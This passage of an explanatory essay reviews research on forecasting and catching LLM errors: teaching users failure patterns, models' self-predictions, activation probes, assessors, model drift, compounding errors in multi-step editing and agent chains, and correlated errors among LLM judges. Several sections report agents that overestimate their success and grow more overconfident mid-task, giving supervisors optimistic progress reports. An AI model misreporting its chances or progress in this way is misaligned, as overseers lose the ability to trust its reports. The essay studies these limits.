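When errors change abruptly from task to task (a smoothness of ν = 1/2 in Gans's notation), his upper limit on her greatest remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly as t^(−1/(d+1)), where t is the number of checks and d now stands for the number of ways in which tasks differ. Halving the limit takes four times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, and 64 times as many if they differ in five. This fits the common experience that people soon learn what works for a fixed template but never quite learn what works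 for open-ended requests.

What a user learns about a system can also go out of date. If the system once failed at a kind of task and she has not used it for that task since, she won't notice when a new version can do it. Gans assumes that updates never make a system worse at any task, so outdated knowledge can only make her too cautious. If an update can also make the system worse at some tasks, she may keep trusting it with them.

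### Whether people can be taught

Someone else could check the AI's output and tell users what to avoid. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with descriptions of where GPT-3.5 succeeds and fails, but people taught these descriptions did no better at answering questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

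Stringham and colleagues first asked whether there was anything to teach. They judged a group of tasks by its coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within it, and by its error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 200 errors, and 40 of them are among 100 problems about fractions, the coverage of fractions is 20% and the error ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three.

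They applied this test to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each requires. GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models had between four and seven. The researchers excluded one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the comparison, although problems that a model always gets wrong would be the easiest to teach.

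So there were patterns to teach, but the lessons may not have described them well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a model's errors had in common, its descriptions came close to the known groups in several cases, scoring near 4 out of 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method, which automatically groups similar questions before describing them, never scored above 3.25.

Scores in the earlier experiment also depended on whether people could answer the questions themselves, so someone who learned when to distrust the model might not score any higher. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions, and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, people without graduate training in computer science improved by 0.20 and the others by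 0.11.

The average combines very different results across subjects. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.87 on questions about global facts and from 0.60 to 0.92 in elementary mathematics. It fell from 0.50 to 0.08 for machine learning and from 0.64 to 0.12 for moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. People can evidently learn a rule about a model's failures but misjudge which questions it applies to.

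The study was small, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group repeated them without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to think. The study is still reasonable evidence that teaching can work when the failures follow a pattern people can recognise.

### Fewer lessons about better models

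GPT-4o has only one teachable group, which gives its users less to remember but lets them foresee a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5's users can. Suppose an older model gets 300 of 1,000 problems wrong and a newer one 100, and that their errors are distributed like those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A user who learns every lesson and follows it perfectly will still meet about 187 errors from the older model and 89 from the newer one. The newer model is still better for her, but 89% of its errors are unforeseen, compared with 62% of the older model's.

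Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. A user who checks answers at random needs about three checks to find an error if one answer in three is wrong, but about a hundred if one in a hundred is wrong, and each check takes as long as before.

However, the number of lessons depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose, an error ratio of 0.5. If a model is right more than two thirds of the time on every kind of task, no group reaches that threshold, even if nearly all the model's errors are of one kind. The medical genetics results suggest this can happen, because those models were almost always right but their few errors still clustered in recognisable kinds of question. Stringham and colleagues point out that in fields such as medicine, a group may be worth teaching even if the model is wrong only one time in four.

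The lesson would have to change at lower error rates. Telling people not to use a model for a kind of task makes sense if it often fails there. If it fails one time in twenty, they would give up nineteen good answers to avoid one bad one, and it would be better to tell them to check those answers first. For the clinic, the lesson might be that the summaries are usually complete but sometimes leave out the second complaint in a long message. The doctor could then open the long messages and trust the summaries of the short ones. But to discover that pattern, somebody would first have to compare many more summaries with the original messages than the five the manager has compared.

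## What models and tests can forecast

If the clinic's manager can't tell which summaries will be wrong, a machine might be able to predict it. She could ask the language model how likely it is to succeed. An engineer with access to the model could look for signs of failure in its internal calculations before it answers. Or someone could train an assessor on a record of the model's successes and failures. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on programming, mathematics and examination questions, because software can mark those answers right or wrong.

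### Asking the model

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They separately had the models write the programs. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve, so their forecasts distinguished those tasks from the others better than chance.

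More capable models didn't generally forecast better. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in overconfidence or discrimination as capability rose. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability, and discrimination seemed to improve too, although most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because a model that reasons before it replies could solve the whole task before giving its estimate, which would then no longer be a forecast. The results therefore describe some of these models in a weaker mode than many people use.

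A second experiment put a price on overconfidence. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying one dollar for success and charging one dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil half of them. If h is the share of feasible contracts it accepts and f the share of infeasible ones, then:

expected profit per contract = ½(h − f) dollars

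A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 70% of feasible contracts (h = 0.7) and 30% of infeasible ones (f = 0.3) earns 20 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones. It could already tell them apart to some extent, but this ability earned it nothing while it accepted nearly every offer.

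Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates remained too high in every model, even after repeated failures.

### Asking again during the work

Barkan and colleagues found that working on a task does not reliably help an agent predict whether it will succeed, even though it can read the files and run the tests. They gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every use of a tool. Only four models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after their first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although they were free to reason in this experiment.

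The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved. It rose more slowly on tasks they eventually failed, but it kept rising, so their estimates distinguished success from failure less well late in the work than at the beginning. A supervisor who asks such an agent about its progress may therefore get an optimistic answer whether or not the agent will succeed.

People may be no better than models at predicting their own performance. In *Quantifying uncert-AInty*, Cash and colleagues (2025) had people and models predict how well they would do at trivia and at interpreting drawings. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's. Nobody has run this comparison on the long programming tasks, and doing so would be expensive.

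### Reading the model before it answers

As a language model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each layer of its network. A linear probe is a small formula that turns one of these lists into a forecast:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues had models answer mathematics and programming problems several times and recorded which ones the models solved. They then fitted w and b so that the formula matched this record as closely as possible, using activations from the end of the request, before the model began its answer.

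For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method that used only the wording of the question reached 0.64. The activations therefore contain information about the model's chances of success that this simple method, at least, could not extract from the wording.

The probes did less well on GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger OpenAI model that reasons at length and that anyone can download. The table gives results for this model, which the researchers ran on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers.

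| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Wording alone (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

As reasoning effort increased, the model's answers improved but the forecasts got worse, plausibly because much of what decides the outcome then happens during the reasoning, after the probe takes its measurement. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information is still there in a different form. But when the same kind of probe was used to predict success rates on competition problems, its forecasts at high effort had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the results.

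Those competition problems came with student results, so the researchers could also use the activations to predict how hard people find each problem. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A probe's accuracy at one prediction is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at another, even with the same model and questions.

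Forecasts may not carry over between subjects either. In *No answer needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) also tried to predict success from activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this method did well on factual questions but had an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school mathematics.

Even a mediocre forecast can save money when errors do little harm. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs to choose which of several models should receive each problem. On one collection of mathematics problems, this method matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

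### Training an assessor

An assessor needs no access to the model's internal calculations. The assessor's maker gives the model thousands of questions, marks the answers, and converts each question into a list of numbers representing its text. The assessor, a simple statistical program, learns to predict the mark from these numbers. It can then predict the mark for a new question before the model is given it.

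*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) built twelve assessors for each of 41 language models, giving 492 pairs. It trained the assessors on part of a collection of more than 11,000 exam questions and tested them on another part. Most pairs scored close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7.

The researchers ranked the pairs by the share of questions a user could keep without exceeding a set error limit, after rejecting those with the lowest forecasts. At a limit of 20%, a user could keep a good share of the questions with the best pairs, partly because the strongest model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at limits of 10% or less, and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%.

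An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 can identify many questions that a model will probably answer correctly, but very few that it will almost certainly answer correctly. A rough calculation illustrates this for a model that is right 75% of the time, assuming that the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The user could keep about 82% of the questions if up to 20% of the answers to them may be wrong, about 24% if the limit is 10%, and only 3% if it is 5%.

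The results were worse on another collection of questions, where different pairs did best. This would matter to the clinic, because its patients' messages don't resemble exam questions.

Assessors can probably do better than PredictaBoard's figures suggest. Its assessors are deliberately basic, since other researchers are invited to beat them, and the models date from about 2024. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite more encouraging work, including a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues in which assessors predicted success on more than a hundred tasks better than the models' own confidence did.

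### What an ordinary user can obtain

Anyone can ask a model for its chance of success, but only people who can see the model's activations can use probes. That means the model's developer or someone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines. The companies that sell access to the leading models don't reveal the activations.

Anyone with enough marked results could in principle build an assessor, but the clinic would need a clinician to compare hundreds or thousands of summaries with the original messages. Each new model would then require new results, although some methods reduce this work by sharing information across models. A platform with many similar customers is better placed to build an assessor than any one of them.

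Rabanser and colleagues argue that practitioners using leading models through the standard interfaces can get only one kind of confidence estimate, the model's own rating after it has finished. This is slightly overstated, because a user can also ask the model beforehand, as Barkan and colleagues did, or send the same request twice and compare the results. But someone who wants a number attached to a finished piece of work usually has only the model's own rating, so it matters how good these ratings are.

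### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, running them as agents on two sets of tasks. The first set has 165 questions from the larger GAIA collection. People can usually answer these questions, but an agent has to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The second set has 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

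Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

Agents still often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and the newest models weren't reliably more consistent than older ones on both sets. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But a model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is why some models scored higher for consistency on GAIA's hardest questions.

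Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed overall (calibration). On GAIA, they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed (discrimination), and some of the newest models were worse.

The paper describes discrimination on the customer service tasks as generally improving, but its appendix shows that for most models, rejecting the least confident results worked no better than rejecting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The appendix also describes all the agents as severely overconfident on these tasks. With only 26 tasks, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails about five, so a few cases can decide a comparison between two models.

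Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the set's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. This improved calibration markedly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Such errors could also explain some of the overconfidence measured on other test sets.

Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. The new versions imitated real users' abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments, and several models did markedly worse with them on GAIA. The clinic manager's five test messages couldn't have revealed this weakness because they were tidy.

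Tool faults, by contrast, hardly affected most models, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls. According to their published pseudocode, the test software then retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. The agent would therefore see a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

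Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each set with only one kind of agent software, so other software could give different results. They add that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, where people often choose a higher temperature.

### Whether better models would make forecasts unnecessary

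While agents still fail at some tasks, reliability measures remain useful because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how avoidable their failures are, as assistants A and B did. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the measures would be redundant for a perfect agent, which would always be consistent and could rightly report 100% confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder tests as models improve.

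The reply is sound, but it leaves out a more modest version of the objection. Higher accuracy reduces the number of errors even if nobody can foresee them, and for many purposes that is enough. If the clinic receives 10,000 messages a year, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would cut the number of wrong summaries from 100 to ten. If the application looked up opening hours, nobody would need to forecast which ten answers would be wrong. But because it summarises symptoms, the clinic would still have to find the ten wrong summaries, and without a useful forecast it would have to read nearly all the original messages.

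Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

### Why forecasts expire

Every forecast described here is based on a model's past behaviour. The model may change while its name stays the same, and its settings, instructions, databases or tools may also change. A probe or assessor fitted to the earlier behaviour will keep producing numbers, with no sign that they are out of date.

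In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One set of 68 cases came from an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, and another of 58 from an invented construction insurance policy. They ran the tests in March 2026 and again about six weeks later, using the same model names.

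| Model and rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 correct | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, including 16 new cases |

In March, the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 were highly predictable. It got seven cases wrong, and when the researchers ran each of those cases ten times, they got no correct answers in 70 attempts. Someone who had learned to keep such cases away from the model would have been right every time in March. By April the model failed only one case in the whole set, so most of that knowledge was out of date.

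Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models changed silently, but their evidence is only suggestive. The uncertainty ranges for the March and April scores overlap, and the changes for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 amount to two cases each, which could be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for Opus, given the 70 failed attempts, so something must have changed there, but it could have been the test. The researchers describe their test software as unchanged, yet the April results come from a separate replication script that reuses the original prompt format.

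Their software had also given them wrong results before. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3, which rose to 64% after they corrected a setting that had cut off some answers. They withdrew another finding, about the effect of reasoning effort, because they couldn't reproduce it and none of their saved scripts could have produced it. They couldn't retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had since retired the model name.

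All three authors list their affiliation as Aethis, a company that makes a rule engine as an alternative to having language models decide such cases. A finding that models drift supports the argument for that product. But the paper also reports that the replication removed most of the engine's advantage over the strongest models on the original tests.

A user can also invalidate a forecast by changing the instructions. When Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, it rejected four eligible applicants instead of seven, but it also accepted twenty ineligible ones. Its accuracy on the spacecraft rules fell from 90% to 65%. With the original instructions, every error had been a wrongful rejection, so a reviewer could have checked only the rejections. After the change, she would have had to check the approvals too.

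Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests at regular intervals. The clinic could keep fifty real messages with summaries that the doctor has approved, and have the application summarize the messages again every month. This would reveal a sudden collapse in quality but not a moderate decline. If the share of bad summaries rose from 2% to 6%, the expected number among the fifty would rise only from one to three. Three or more would also turn up in about 8% of monthly tests if the share had stayed at 2%.

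## How errors accumulate through a chain of steps

Forecasts and tests usually cover one answer at a time, but in the clinic's application each summary also determines an appointment and goes into the patient's file. An agent that writes software may take dozens of steps before anyone checks the result. Whether the whole chain succeeds depends on how often each step fails and whether later steps correct the failure or build on it.

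### What later steps do to an error

A later step can correct an error, pass it on unchanged, amplify it or hide it. Suppose a patient writes that she takes 5 mg of a medicine and the summary gives 50 mg. If the application compares the summary with her last prescription, it may correct the dose. If it copies "50 mg" into her file, it passes the error on. If it uses the dose to calculate how many tablets she needs for three months, it amplifies the error, because the tablet count is now wrong too. If a later summary mentions only "a high dose", it hides the error, because it is still misleading but no longer includes a number that someone could compare with the prescription.

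### The compounding rule

If each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, two steps both succeed with probability r × r. For n steps:

chance of no error = rⁿ

If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a chain of 20 steps has a 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, chance of being error-free. About a third of such chains therefore contain at least one error. If a check after every step catches and repairs half the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of an error-free chain rises to 0.99²⁰, or 0.82.

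The rule assumes that every step is equally reliable and that steps fail independently. It also assumes that no later step corrects an error by luck and that the check never makes correct work wrong. Any error, however trivial, counts as a failure of the whole chain.

The assumption of independence matters most. Suppose a model never fails on half of all documents and succeeds at 96% of steps on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 98%, but 72% of its 20-step chains are free of errors. If the model instead fails at every step on 2% of documents and never fails on the rest, 98% of the chains are free of errors. Failures that always occur on the same documents, like assistant A's failures on dates, compound less than failures that occur at random.

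### Twenty edits to the same document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens to real documents over 20 interactions with a model. Their test, DELEGATE-52, consists of edits that a second instruction can undo. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger, ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without anyone marking the edits. Ten such round trips make up the 20 interactions.

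The test covers 52 fields, from Python programming and accounting to recipes and music notation. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts a document's content and scores how much of it survives. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers a recipe's score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

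All 19 models damaged the documents. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of their score by the end, and the average loss across all models was 50%. The score gives important content more weight, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the lines are wrong.

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the files. The researchers consider a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

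Most documents lost their content in a few large failures, although the averages suggest slow decay. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused at least 80% of the total loss in every model. The weakest models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. Most of the damage from the strongest models was content that stayed in the document but was wrong.

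A short trial would not have revealed how the models would do later. GPT 5 scored 91.5% after one round trip but 48.3% after ten, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1% to 64.1%. Longer documents also degraded more. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues then gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored an average of 6 points lower with the tools. They had to read two to five times as much text, and the edits required judgement about the content, which a short program couldn't supply.

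### Why the models did better than the rule predicts

If r is the share of content that survives a round trip, the compounding rule gives a prediction for these scores. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip, so the rule predicts 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, after ten, but the model kept 71.5%.

| Model | After one round trip | Rule's prediction for ten | Score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
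| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All 19 models finished above the rule's prediction. GPT 5.4 also had large failures in fewer runs than the rule predicts, even though the rule is better suited to these failures because each one either happens or doesn't. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a failure of at least 10 points. At that rate, 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. Among runs with no large failure so far, the chance of a first one fell from about 14% in the first round trip to about 4% in the last.

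Part of the explanation is that the models repeated some edits, because most documents came with fewer than ten different ones. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, it kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied. They conclude that each new kind of edit introduces its own kinds of error, while repetition lets a model settle into a stable cycle. A likely reason is that the first pass already removes whatever that edit tends to damage, though the experiment doesn't test this.

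The documents probably also differ in difficulty. If the harder ones fail early, those still intact are mostly easy, so the failure rate falls. This too is an inference from the pattern of failures.

Dependence between steps can also make results worse. A language model reviewed a sample of the edits and classified about 8% of those in the lowest-scoring round trips as impossible to carry out, because earlier errors had removed content they needed. GPT 5 scored below the rule's prediction from its second round trip to its sixth, then ended above it. Users therefore can't treat the rule as a worst case, even though it was too pessimistic over ten round trips.

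### How far these results apply

In May 2026, after the paper had attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) warned against reading too much into it. The paper describes a stress test in which nobody checks the work between steps, and it doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. Microsoft adds that the basic set of tools doesn't represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage through repeated checks and software built for a particular field. This is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of such systems.

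Another objection is that people rarely ask for an edit and then its reverse. Each round trip contains two edits, and the score doesn't show which one did the damage. A bad edit that is easy to undo may even score well. In the reviewed sample, the models carried out only part of the instruction in about 17% of steps, so the scores may be too high as well as too low.

The test also excludes tasks that can't be exactly reversed, such as making a letter friendlier or writing a summary, which leaves things out on purpose. The results therefore can't provide an error rate for the clinic, but they suggest that the manager should test a whole chain of steps rather than only the first.

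After 20 interactions, GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Given this rapid improvement, newer models would probably score higher, but no scores for them appear to have been published.

### Errors that pass between agents

In DELEGATE-52, one model edits the same document repeatedly. Other systems divide the work among several agents, and each agent changes the form of what it receives. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built such a system to write financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns them into prose, and the fourth reviews the report. Each agent after the first receives only the text that the previous agent wrote.

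In one illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer has no filings to check the report against, and approves it because its parts are consistent.

Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into the first agent's output and followed them through the chain. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of them at the first stage and 50.9% in the final report. Some of this decline may come from numbers that later agents left out. In another run without checks, 39% of the wrong numbers never reached the final report.

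The researchers then added an automatic check after each of the first three agents, which compared the numbers with the source data and passed corrections to the next agent. They describe an error's progress as a Markov process, a series of changes in which each one's probability depends only on the present state. The wrong number starts as a plain fact, then becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. The escape probability is the chance that an error gets past a check.

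| Position of the check | Errors caught | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| After the first agent | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| After the second agent | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| After the third agent | 10.7% | 89.3% |

The chance of escaping all three is the product of the escape probabilities:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

In the experiment, 16.2% of the wrong numbers survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them. The checks were not independent. Three independent checks with these rates would have caught about 89% of the errors, but these three together caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone.

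The rise from 24.6% to 89.3% probably exaggerates how hard errors become to catch. The published uncertainty ranges are consistent with each check's percentage being calculated from all 346 wrong numbers, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only about 85 remained in the third agent's text, and the third check flagged about 37. If those 37 were among the 85, the check caught more than 40% of the remaining errors.

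Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. With a single check at the end, 58.4% of the wrong numbers survived, compared with 60.7% with no check. But the final check could only report errors, while earlier checks could also correct them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A final check that sent the report back for repair might do much better.

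Checking early still makes sense, because the first check caught nearly as many errors as all three combined. At that point the number is still in the same form as in the filing, so a simple program can compare the two. The equivalent in the clinic would be to compare the summary with the patient's message before the application books anything.

In this experiment, correcting errors early lowered the reports' quality rating to 3.93 out of 5, from 4.44 with only a final check. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, leaving a gap.

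### When later agents help

Adding agents doesn't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents revise one another's answers in ten subjects and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Unlike in the financial reports, every agent in these chains saw the original request and all the earlier answers. This may explain the improvement, because each agent could return to the question instead of building on the last agent's version. But the agents may also have lowered the score by removing or softening doubtful claims, which would fit the slight loss of accuracy.

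Whether an agent amplifies or corrects errors is something that engineers can measure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a method called REPA for this purpose. They run the same task twice, once with an inserted error, and have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. From many such pairs they estimate how strongly each agent responds:

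change in output = M × change in input

In the simplest case, M is a single number. An agent with M = 0.5 halves the difference it receives, and one with M = 1.2 enlarges it by 20%. If the first passes its output to the second, the final difference is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the original. The full method uses a table of numbers for M, because one kind of error can lead to another. Where several agents feed into one, it adds the contributions from each path.

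This approach replaces the single r of the compounding rule with a separate measurement for each agent. Across three Qwen models, its predictions of how strongly different systems respond to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses. A statistical model that predicted the result without following the steps reached 0.47.

REPA predicts how much an inserted error changes the final output, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. It also requires paired test runs, which the clinic's manager couldn't set up herself, though her platform might be able to.

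Yu and colleagues also used REPA to find the agents most in need of help. When they gave those agents additional source material, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no additional material, and the systems processed 16% more tokens. That comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain came from choosing the right agents. The best place for a check was the first handover in Singh and Pawar's chain, but it may differ in other systems, depending on how the agents connect and which of them make errors worse.

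### Why a second model is a weak check

The simplest check to add is another language model, which works best if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 90% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, and the second approves an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If their errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, and it picks the same wrong option in a third of those cases. It therefore approves only about 3% of the first model's wrong answers.

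Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer far more often than chance would predict. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

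Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. This agreement can make checking much less effective. If the second model in the example is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the errors instead of 3%.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because nearly everyone finds some wrong options plausible. Faulty answer keys could also add to the agreement, since two models that both give the right answer would appear to share an error. This might partly explain why accurate models agree so often. But when Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, which is consistent with the judges sharing those models' mistakes. The overestimate was often largest for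 models from the judge's own company.

The later paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar patterns. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

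Adding judges helps little for the same reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checks, finds that nine leading models used as judges are about as informative as two independent votes. It also finds that models used as checkers tend to accept too much. A check that catches half of all errors may catch every error of one kind and none of another, in which case running it twice would still miss half of them.

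Some automatic checks do considerably better. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two checks on errors that language models had made when translating planning problems into mathematics. They caught between 67% and 95% of the errors, depending on the check and the type of error. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses a program that needs little computation, rather than a second language model, to test individual claims while a model is still reasoning about a mathematics problem. The program found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and accuracy improved among the answers it flagged.

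A program that recalculates a sum is unlikely to share the model's misconceptions. A second language model may also be more useful if it receives evidence that the first step left out. In the clinic, a model that reads only the summary can't detect that the summary omits the patient's chest tightness, but a model that also reads her message might. Whether human reviewers making the same comparison would notice such omissions is a separate question.

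### How uncertainty disappears between steps

Often, one step passes only text to the next, without the probabilities that would show where errors are likely. Suppose a model summarising a badly spelled message gives "5 mg" a probability of 0.55 and "50 mg" 0.45. The software picks "5 mg", and the summary doesn't mention the alternative. The next model then processes that dose in the same way as one the patient had stated clearly.

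*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem and illustrates it with an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether he can approve a laptop for a contractor under the travel budget. The search finds rules about employees but very little about contractors. If the software records this gap, it can search again, warn the employee or send the question to a person. If it gives the model only the passages it found, the model may write a fluent answer with no sign that the relevant rule was missing.

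If a component doesn't pass on a warning, later supervision can't recover it. Even when a component does pass on a confidence figure, the next one may misinterpret it, for example by treating the probability of one word as the confidence for a whole answer. A score may also be reliable enough for deciding which drafts a person should read first, but not for approving drafts automatically. Xia and colleagues therefore propose recording what each figure refers to, whose uncertainty it expresses and what decision it is meant to support.

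Their paper offers a way to describe such losses but doesn't measure how often they occur. Better records also wouldn't make a poor confidence estimate informative, and the estimates that agents gave in Rabanser and colleagues' tests often failed to separate correct work from wrong. The clinic's application could avoid relying on these estimates by storing each statement in a summary with the sentence from the patient's message that supports it. A later reader could then check the dose against that sentence, but she would still need the full message to notice an omission.

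## Applications built by people who cannot read the code

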